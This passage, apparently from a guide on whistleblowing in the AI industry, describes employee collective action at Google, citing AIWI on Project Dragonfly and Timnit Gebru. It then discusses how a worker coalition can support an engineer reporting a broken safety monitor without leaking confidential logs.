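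Some evidence suggests that staff can influence a company by acting together. AIWI lists collective action by employees among the support that Jack Poulson received in 2018. He spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned and spoke publicly. Google later ended the project. AIWI also reports that a letter received 7,000 signatures after the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and that the company changed its AI ethics function.

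A coalition is better at pressing for a general change, such as a rule that no release may rely on an unmonitored test, than at dealing with one broken monitor, because it has no authority to open the log. Posting the log in a group chat with employees of other companies would also be a leak. Large campaigns can become less effective too. Some AI workers joked in September that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, and an executive who receives many letters about the pace of AI may not notice one about a particular test. Coalition members can still help the engineer without seeing anything confidential, by explaining how to report, recommending a lawyer, and objecting publicly if the company retaliates.
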